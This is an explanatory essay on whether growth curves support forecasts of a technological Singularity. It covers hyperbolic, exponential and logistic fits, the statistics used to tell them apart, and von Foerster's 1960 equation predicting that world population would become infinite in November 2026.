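# Accelerating technological change and whether growth curves support predictions of a Singularity

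## What the Singularity claim says and which growth curves bear on it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological change becomes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Most writers who expect it think that machines more intelligent than humans will bring it about. Many also give a date, which often comes from a growth curve. The forecaster plots some record of the past, such as world population, economic output or the computing power that a dollar buys, fits a curve to the points, and extends it until it reaches something remarkable. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), for instance, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2023.

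A Singularity forecast based on a growth curve can be wrong because another curve fits the data as well or better, or because the forecaster misinterprets the curve. Different kinds of growth curves yield dates in different ways, and most yield no date without additional assumptions.

### How the idea took shape

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the practice of extrapolating from growth curves to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" entered the discussion in the 1950s, in a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled discussing how accelerating technology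 seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but his account doesn't include a date or a growth curve.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a cause for the Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument is based on this feedback loop and does not depend on a historical trend.

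Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the loop to a trend in computer hardware. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity; without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

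Kurzweil made the growth curve central to the Singularity claim. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* introduced a "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance provides better tools for making the next, and his 2001 essay expressed the law in equations. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and dated it to 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024).

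### The event and the equation

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. In 2005 Kurzweil gave the example of 1/x, which exceeds every limit as x shrinks towards zero. An equation for growth over time has a finite-time singularity if the quantity in it reaches infinity at a definite date. The real quantity it describes need never come near infinity, and usually cannot.

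A historical Singularity does not require a mathematical singularity in a growth curve, nor does it follow from one. An equation that reaches infinity at a finite date may fit the past growth of a population that later levels off without upheaval. Technology growing at a constant percentage could eventually change human life beyond recognition without ever becoming infinite.

Popular accounts conflate exponential growth with a mathematical singularity. In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* of *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually by shooting off towards infinity, and identifies the function as the rate of progress. He then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend, but an exponential has no such point. Kurzweil has corrected this himself several times. In his 2005 book, he wrote that growth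 rates would look vertical to an unenhanced human but remain finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see, and that densities there are large but not infinite.

A growth curve measures how large something is or how fast it is changing, while the Singularity claim is partly about whether people can foresee what comes next. Even a perfect extrapolation therefore needs a further premise to support the claim, either that change above a certain pace becomes unpredictable or that the growing quantity will at some level produce minds greater than human ones. Vinge relied on the second premise. Hardware growth mattered to him because he thought human-level machines were unlikely before hardware matched the brain.

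### Growth curves and their doubling times

The easiest way to tell the main curves apart is by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year takes one year to reach 2, two more to reach 4 and four more to reach 8, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. A quantity growing at 10% a year, compounded continuously, doubles in just under seven years.

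Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink. Whether the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how quickly they shrink. In doubly exponential growth, where the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. The doubling times eventually fall roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of that series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If the factor is two, the doubling times fall like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, a series that adds up to 2. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the quantity reaches infinity on a date that can be calculated.

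A logistic curve (also called a sigmoid or S-curve) looks like an exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level and the first doubling takes ten years, each of the first six doublings takes between 10 and 10.5 years, a variation too small to detect in most real records. The ninth takes 16 years, and a tenth never happens because it would pass the ceiling.

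| Curve | What one doubling does to the growth rate | Successive doubling times, if the first is 10 years | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Halves it | 10, 20, 40, 80 | No |
| Logistic | Lowers it, at first very slightly | About 10 for a long while, then longer, then no more doublings | No |
| Exponential | Leaves it unchanged | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No |
| Doubly exponential (starting from 2) | Adds a fixed amount | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 | No |
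| Hyperbolic (rate doubles each time) | Multiplies it by a fixed factor | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Yes, after 20 years |

### The feedback exponent

One short equation covers several of these cases:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the quantity, the growth rate is its proportional increase per year, and s is the growth rate when y equals 1. The feedback exponent, B, sets how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is negative, growth is slower than exponential, and B = −1 gives a straight line.

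The date of the infinity follows from adding up time. At size y the quantity is growing by s × y^(B+1) a year, so a small step upwards takes the length of the step divided by that speed. Adding the times for every step from the starting size y0 to infinity gives a finite total whenever B is positive:

time to infinity = 1 / (B × s × y0^B)

If y0 = 1, s = 10% a year and B = 1, the formula predicts that the quantity becomes infinite after 1/0.1 = 10 years. It reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, 10 after nine and 100 after 9.9, then climbs from 100 to 1,000 in the next 33 days. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would reach only 2.7 by year ten. The date is also very sensitive to B. Reducing B to 0.5 moves the date to year 20, and reducing it to 0.1 moves it to year 100, although all three curves start at the same size and the same 10% growth rate.

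The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an early model of this sort by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985 Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research that makes computers faster, so that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. This is a mathematical version of Good's loop, with B = 1. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

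Ord warns that accelerating growth does not by itself imply a date for a singularity. In the power equation, growth is exponential when B = 0, and any B above zero produces a singularity in finite time. Other equations give growth between these two cases. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of y instead of a power of y, growth is doubly exponential, so y accelerates forever but never becomes infinite in finite time. A forecaster who finds shrinking doubling times in a record and fits the power equation to it has therefore assumed a singularity by choosing that equation.

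### Two routes from a curve to a date

An exponential curve has the same shape at every point, because moving ten years forward has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis. Many presentations point to a "knee" where the line turns upwards, but its position depends on how tall the chart is. In 2005 Kurzweil placed his own time at the beginning of the knee, and his 2024 book placed the early 2020s in the sharply steepening part. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, ran into the same difficulty in July 2026, when he said that the world was now in the singularity and also that the transition was part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. If the transition does follow a single exponential, the curve cannot show that the present moment is special.

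A date therefore has to come from a threshold outside the curve. The forecaster picks a level that matters for some independent reason, typically computing power equal to a human brain, and finds when the curve reaches it. Kurzweil's 2045 is one such date, which he tied on the website for *The Singularity Is Near* to the creation that year of machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The curve gives no reason to choose a billion over a million, which would describe a transformed world about as well. With a doubling every year, a threshold of a million would make the date a decade earlier.

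Kurzweil reasonably replied to worries about the hardware threshold that, under exponential growth, errors in it shift the predicted date only a little. If computing power doubles yearly, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the prediction a little over three years too early. The reply is weaker when the uncertainty is large or the doubling slow. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe. If the second group was right, the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. The two guesses differ by about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years at one doubling a year and 46 at one every two years. A hardware threshold can also only help predict when the machinery will be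 affordable, not whether anyone will know how to make it think.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, preferred a doubly exponential curve, which has no mathematical singularity and so also needs an outside threshold. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he first assumed that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Adding exponentially growing spending on computation makes the growth doubly exponential, and he judged that this matched the data so far. He also worked out the hyperbolic case and showed that it has a singularity, but set it aside because infinite knowledge was "hard to imagine" given finite matter and energy.

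The equation of a hyperbolic curve contains a date on which the quantity becomes infinite. This makes the curve attractive for predictions, because the date doesn't depend on an outside threshold, such as how much computing equals a mind. But no population or economy can become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then. He compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model often shows where the model must break down and some missing effect must take over.

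A hyperbola may still describe growth well for a while, just as an exponential often describes the early part of an S-curve. In the ten-year example above, if the equation held until a month before the calculated date, the quantity would have grown more than a hundredfold by then. If the equation failed after five years, the quantity would only have doubled. The calculated date is the same in both cases. Growth must depart from the equation by that date, but the date doesn't show how large the quantity will be when that happens, or whether it will then keep growing fast, slow down or shrink.

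## How growth curves are fitted and told apart

Each step in extending a growth curve can change the forecast. A forecaster first chooses a quantity, a period, some candidate curves and a way to measure how far each curve misses the data. They then estimate each curve's parameters, compare the results and, if they are careful, test the curves on data they held back.

### The quantity and the period

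Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, fitted a curve to the progress of infantry weapons over 800 years, from longbows to assault rifles. Projectile energy, an obvious measure of progress, rose and fell without a regular trend. They therefore combined muzzle velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into one figure, raising each to a power and multiplying the results. They chose the powers by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, so that the figure would follow a smooth curve over time.

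The figure did follow a growth curve closely, but Kott and colleagues built it to grow smoothly, so its smoothness is weak evidence that weapons improved that way. Forecasters who try several existing measures and keep the most regular one face a milder form of the same problem. A record that starts in a slump or stops in a boom will skew any curve fitted to it, and a short record may not contain the years in which the candidate curves differ.

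### Three curves that start alike

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first grow by about 10% a year, compounded continuously. After t years, the exponential reaches e^(0.1t), the ten-year hyperbola from the earlier example, with a feedback exponent of 1, reaches 1/(1 − 0.1t), and a logistic with a ceiling of 100 reaches 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.1t)).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola (B = 1) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
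|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 24 | 11.0 | Infinite in year 10 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 148 | | 60 |

If measurements are uncertain by 10%, the hyperbola is hard to tell from the exponential or the logistic for nearly four years. Those two stay within 10% of each other for 24 years, by which time both have grown about tenfold.

In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster has to estimate both the starting value and the growth rate. An exponential that starts at 1.10 and grows by 8.8% a year stays within about 10% of the logistic for 42 years, until the logistic has reached 40. Another exponential, which starts at 0.91 and grows by 17.7% a year, stays about as close to the hyperbola for seven of the ten years before the hyperbola becomes infinite.

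### Errors on raw values and on logarithms

Least squares can measure errors in the original units or in logarithms, and the choice can change which curve fits better. Suppose a quantity was 1 early in the record and 100 late in it. Curve P gives 2 and 100, and curve Q gives 1 and 110. In the original units, P has a squared error of 1 and Q has one of 100, so P fits better. In natural logarithms, the error depends only on the ratio of the curve to the data. P's early value is twice the data, a squared error of 0.48, while Q's late value is 10% too high, a squared error of 0.009, so Q fits better by a factor of about 50.

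When a quantity has grown a thousandfold, a curve fitted to its raw values depends mostly on the last few points. Fitting the logarithms instead gives a 10% error the same weight in every century, even those for which the figures are largely guesswork.

Whether to fit a curve to raw values or to their logarithms depends on how the errors behave. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025) uses least squares on raw values when errors add to the quantity, and on logarithms when they multiply it. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) checked this before fitting, found that the scatter in its biological data grew in proportion to the values, and used logarithms. The uncertainty in population and output estimates is also often proportional to their size, which favours logarithms.

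However, Packard (2024) warns in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry* that even a good straight-line fit on logarithms can give a misleading picture of the original values. He recommends fitting several curves to the untransformed data, with different assumptions about the errors, and then choosing among them. One reason is that a fit on logarithms predicts the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average. The ordinary average is about 13% higher when the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, according to the formula in *An Urban Scaling Estimation Method in a Heterogeneity Variance Perspective*.

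How errors are treated can also shift the end date of a fitted hyperbola. Researchers who forecast landslides and eruptions often plot 1 divided by the rate of movement against time. If the rate rises hyperbolically with an exponent of 1, this gives a straight line that reaches zero at the end date. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested a general version of the method on 200 simulated records, all with a true end date of day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the method gave a date that was too early for every simulation. The transformation had distorted the errors, so they no longer had the bell-shaped distribution that a straight-line fit assumes. Fitting the same equation while keeping the original errors gave dates much closer to day 1,000. For the earthquakes before the 1989 eruption of Etna, the straight-line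 method routinely forecast dates that had already passed.

### Why a high R² proves little

Forecasters often report R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. When the data rise over time, most of the variation is the growth itself, so almost any rising curve scores well.

The hyperbola in the example shows that the wrong type of curve can still have a high R². An exponential fitted to the hyperbola's exact values for years 0 to 7, by least squares on logarithms, has an R² of 0.97. But it predicts 4.1 for year 9, when the hyperbola has reached 10.

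In a larger test, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010, *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*) simulated thousands of noisy records from a known S-shaped curve and fitted nine S-shaped curves to each. Even with the most noise, average R² was above 0.99 for nearly every model that resembled the true one, and for the poorer ones too. With medium noise, picking the curve with the highest R², adjusted for the number of parameters, found the right curve only 48% of the time.

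The order of the errors is more informative. The hyperbola lies above the fitted exponential in years 0 and 1, below it in years 2 to 6, and above it again in year 7. Each error tends to resemble the one before, which statisticians call serial correlation. Independent measurement errors would change sign more irregularly, so long runs of the same sign suggest that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures serial correlation by dividing the sum of the squared changes between successive errors by the sum of the squared errors. It is 0.73 here, whereas it is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike.

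Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, explained why economists should distrust a regression with a high R² and a low Durbin–Watson value. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. In about three quarters of 100 trials, the standard test wrongly found a relationship. They also cited a study of Britain from 1947 to 1962 that related consumption to the money stock and other spending, with an adjusted R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson value of 0.59. When the study used changes instead of levels, adjusted R² fell to −0.03.

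Curves fitted against time carry the same risk. *Trends versus random walks time series analysis* (1988) examined what happens when a researcher fits a time trend to a random walk. Standard tests were poor at telling trends from random walks, but the Durbin–Watson statistic was a useful warning.

Serial correlation doesn't always mean the curve is wrong. A plague can hold a population below its trend for generations, so errors can persist even around the right curve. A forecaster can build such lasting shocks into the model, as the economist David Roodman did for world output. Whether or not the curve is right, serially correlated points provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because each largely repeats the one before.

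### Penalties for extra parameters

A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, has an advantage in any contest over fit. The power equation for growth includes the exponential as the special case B = 0, so with B left free it can never fit worse. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges for this flexibility. For least-squares fits it is:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower AIC is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k × ln(n), which is a larger penalty when there are eight or more points. With 26 points, an extra parameter has to reduce RSS by more than 7% to lower the AIC, and by nearly 12% to lower the BIC.

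In Spiess and Neumeyer's simulations, a small-sample version of the AIC found the right curve 83% of the time, and the BIC 84%, at the medium noise level. At the highest noise level, equal to 4% of the range of the data, both rates fell to about 49%.

These criteria rank only the curves being compared, and the best of them may still be wrong. Scores are comparable only between fits to the same data, so a forecaster can't directly compare a score from raw values with one from logarithms. The usual formula also treats the errors as independent. If the errors are serially correlated, it exaggerates how strongly the data favour the best-scoring curve.

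### Plots against "years before the singularity"

A hyperbola with B = 1 has the form y = C/(T − t), where T is the end date. It becomes a straight line on a log-log plot of y against the years remaining before T. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) used such a plot for the pace of milestones in a list that Kurzweil had charted. He chose the end date that gave the best fit, 2029, and reported an R² of 0.999. He doesn't expect an explosion then, and thinks the pace will more likely begin to slow.

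Drawing the axis requires first choosing an end date, T. Each equal step along the axis divides the time remaining before T by the same factor, from 1,000 years to 100 to 10, so the line can continue forever without reaching T, and the chart cannot show anything after T. Choosing the T that makes the line straightest also adds a parameter, which R² does not adjust for.

This procedure can produce an end date where none exists. Fitting a hyperbola with B = 1 on logarithms to ten years of the exact exponential from the example gives a best T of year 16, with an R² of 0.98. With twenty years of the same exponential, the best T moves to about year 23, and R² is still 0.93.

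Letting the slope of the line vary helps, because the best end date for a perfect exponential then correctly recedes to infinity. With a few noisy points, though, the fit may still give a finite date by chance. Korotayev let the slope vary and got almost exactly the value that a hyperbola with B = 1 requires. That is better evidence than his R², which would be high for many curves over a record spanning billions of years.

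The date from which a plot counts back the years can also create or hide a break in the trend. A reader of the essay *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* objected to its plot of economic doubling times against years before 2020. Moving the date to 2050 or 2100 drew the most recent points closer together, and a straight line could then pass close to all the points.

Some charts count back from the present instead. The writer Kevin Kelly objected on his blog, The Technium, that any such chart puts the singularity at "now", no matter when someone draws it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a reply to criticism of one of these charts accepted that the chart shows only past acceleration and that extending the line is "not valid".

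A fairer test compares the hyperbola with an exponential and reports how uncertain the end date is. Zaccagnino, Sornette and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating unrest at Campi Flegrei signals a critical transition*, did this for a volcanic area near Naples where the ground has been rising since 2005. By the AIC, an equation with a finite-time singularity fitted both the uplift and the earthquakes better than an exponential did for most of the starting dates they tried, though this is evidence only about the growth so far. The fit to the uplift gave an end date in late 2033 and the fit to the earthquakes gave one in 2031, with a combined 95% range from 2030 to 2034. They interpret the end date as the time of a change of regime, which need not be an eruption.

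### Estimating a ceiling

The logistic in the example grows at 9.9% at the start, 9% when the quantity reaches 10, and 5% at the midpoint, when it reaches 50. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100, the growth rate at a quantity of 10 would be 9.9%. At that stage, a forecaster would have to distinguish 9% growth from 9.9% to tell the two ceilings apart.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain that data from before a sigmoid's midpoint help estimate the initial growth rate but not the ceiling, and that the reverse is true of data from after the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports an extremely wide range of possible ceilings from early and middle data.

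Both results assume that the curve is a logistic, whose growth rate begins to fall immediately. Sandberg and colleagues also considered S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements could not reveal where the ceiling is. Fitting a logistic to such data would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but it would come from the choice of curve.

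Early estimates also tend to predict a slowdown too soon. Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated ceiling drifts towards twice the current level and the estimated midpoint towards the present. In one of their examples, a July 2020 paper forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

Outside knowledge can help fit a logistic curve. A disease can't infect more people than there are, for instance, and other evidence sometimes fixes the growth rate. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Individual estimates varied much more than these averages.

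### Testing on data held back

In a hindcast, the forecaster fits a curve only to data from before some past date, then compares its predictions with the later data. This quickly shows that some curves are wrong. For example, the exponential fitted to the hyperbola predicted less than half the true value for year 9.

A wrong curve can also pass a hindcast test. An exponential fitted to the first 18 years of the logistic predicts the value at year 24 to within 4%, but by year 50 its prediction is more than twice the true value. A successful hindcast over six years is therefore weak evidence that a forecast over thirty years will be accurate.

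Many technology forecasts have never been tested on held-back data. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of work on extending technology trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) read 327 papers in full. Only 25 met their criteria of describing the methods and data clearly and testing the forecasts on held-back data. No single method performed best across all 25. For example, the Gompertz S-curve beat the logistic on fuel-cell patents, while a standard time-series method beat another S-curve on laser patents. One of the 25 papers, by Farmer and Lafond, used hindcasts on 53 technologies to estimate how uncertain such forecasts are.

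In their study of small arms, Kott and colleagues made hindcasts by fitting five curves to the data available in 1800 and in 1900. They then averaged the percentage errors in the later years.

| Curve for small arms | R² | BIC (lower is better) | Average hindcast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Logarithm rises with the square of time | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Logarithm rises with the cube of time | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
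| Doubly exponential | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Two exponentials, with a break in 1832 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

The curve with a break in 1832 had the best R² and BIC but ranked fourth of five in the hindcasts. Kott and colleagues preferred the square-of-time curve, which had the lowest hindcast error and few parameters. They rejected the exponential largely because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which they thought implausible given how hard weapon makers had worked to raise it.

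Their hindcasts were still easier than real forecasts. They re-estimated the curves from only the earlier data, but they chose the four weapon properties and the five candidate curves after seeing the whole record. A forecaster in 1800 would have had no reason to expect a break in 1832.

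## World population and the predicted singularity of November 2026

The best-known date predicted from a hyperbolic curve, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students at the University of Illinois. As November 2026 approached, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

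### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow one reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students thought people might be different because they communicate. A cooperating population can act like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play better. In their model, the growth rate therefore rises with a power of the population.

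To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so each doubling of the population also doubled its growth rate. Under this equation, the next doubling always takes about half the time left before November 2026. In 1960, the doubling time was 33 or 34 years. It would have fallen to about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

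The fit put the end date at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, a range too wide to identify a particular day. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster looked near the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th, according to an article from Science excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The date was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

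Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their forecast was fairly safe because it extended a 1,958-year record by only 68 years, or 4%. But the forecast period contained much more growth than the record did. By their equation, the population doubled nearly five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would double six more times by November 2025 and infinitely many times in the final year.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This tests only whether the predicted date remains stable as data accumulate, although it resembles a hindcast. Data ending in 1958 could not show whether population would follow the steepest part of the curve.

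### The equation and the counts

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN count (billions) | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times the count |

The equation's prediction rose above the actual world population in the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the change to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the actual population still above the prediction in 1994. The predicted and actual populations were within about 2% of each other in both years.

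The growth rate had departed from the equation much earlier. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, report that the population reached 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in 1999. Growth therefore averaged 2.1% a year from 1960 to 1974, 1.7% from 1974 to 1987 and 1.5% from 1987 to 1999. The equation requires 1.7%, 2.1% and 3.0% for the same periods.

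So by the second interval growth was slowing, though the equation predicted that it would speed up. But population had started above the curve, and slower growth brought it closer. In 1990 the equation's total was off by less than 6%, which was less than its typical error on the data used to fit it. Growth had stopped accelerating two decades earlier, but anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that the forecast was doing well.

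Demographers had expected the forecast to fail sooner. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Critics also pointed out that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. They were right, but the equation doesn't predict doubling that fast until the middle of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion, so their objection couldn't show how long before the singularity the equation would fail.

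### What the authors meant

In October 2026, Science published the economist Javier Birchenall's reflection on the paper. Slashdot quotes his conclusion that the failure illustrates "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, whose early career von Foerster had supported, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a population that adapts, and to urge people to limit their numbers before the planet's limits did.

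The second aim is clear in the paper, which ends by proposing a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady. By the paper's calculation, this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The first aim is harder to find. Von Foerster and his students wrote that they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, because it had done so for a hundred.

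Von Foerster's later conduct doesn't settle whether the paper was a joke. He defended it in the letters pages of Science and never admitted to joking. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in his archive that he wrote a withering answer to one letter, then hurried to revise it when he learned that the letter was a joke. MacEachern doubts that the authors expected humanity to end on the predicted day, and their subtitle makes the prediction conditional on past growth continuing, which it didn't. The paper is therefore a poor example of scientists believing in a doomsday, but its equation is still a fair test of how long a well-fitting hyperbola can be trusted.

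### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model, which Korotayev sets out in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, combines two assumptions. The first comes from Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can feed, and population rises to that limit, so population and technology grow at the same rate. The second is that a larger population contains proportionally more people who come up with new ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together they give:

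growth rate of population = constant × population

This is the power equation with a feedback exponent of 1, very close to the exponent from the 1960 fit. Korotayev illustrates it with a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. Technology must have improved about tenfold to feed everyone. Ten times as many potential inventors now improve technology at ten times the percentage rate, so the number of people added each year rises a hundredfold.

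Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the size of the population and found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth roughly half a percentage point higher. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. However, for nearly all of that million years the population was well under a billion and its growth rate was close to zero, so those points cluster at one end of the line. Its slope depends mostly on the last few centuries, when many things besides population were increasing.

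His second test avoids this problem by comparing places instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced faster. By about 1500, when European voyages reconnected most of them, the regions ranked as the model predicts. The connected landmass of Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, the inhabitants had died out. The test covers only five regions, and a large landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order.

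The isolation that made this comparison possible is also a problem for the equation. The equation makes growth depend on the total population of the world, but inventors in Tasmania could not help farmers in China. Korotayev considers this the main reason social scientists have rejected hyperbolic models. He replies that by the end of the first millennium BC, the overwhelming majority of people belonged to one network of exchange across Eurasia, although a major innovation could take centuries to cross it. Part of his evidence for such an early network is that population grew hyperbolically at the time. That argument assumes the model he is defending, and it relies on population estimates because nobody recorded the figures.

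### Figures for the distant past

Modern series for world population join several sources. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses HYDE, a Dutch reconstruction, for figures up to 1799, the Gapminder project for 1800 to 1949, and the United Nations and the World Bank for later years. Johansen and Sornette warn that world figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression. A smooth curve fitted to these figures will partly reproduce the smoothness their compilers introduced, and neighbouring points are not independent measurements.

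Population estimates can disagree widely. The doomsday equation gives a population of 95 million for the year 0, and it typically differs from the 24 estimates by only 7%, so the earliest of them can't have been far from that figure. Johansen and Sornette put the population two thousand years ago at about 300 million and say it took more than 1,600 years to double, whereas by the equation it grows more than fivefold by 1650.

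Higher estimates of ancient populations imply slower growth before modern times, which changes the shape of the curve. Yakovenko divides the record into four stages. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, with the population increasing by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then became faster than exponential, and around 1700 it sped up again and followed a much steeper hyperbola until 2000. He attributes this second acceleration to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The fourth stage is the slowdown after 2000.

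The curve that fits his figures up to 1700 becomes infinite in the year 3130. A forecaster using these data in 1700 would have placed doomsday about 1,100 years later than von Foerster did, which undermines the claim about what Elizabeth I could have predicted. The mismatch also leaves much less evidence for the 1960 equation, because the population doubled fewer than three and a half times between 1700 and 2000.

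### Why the loop broke

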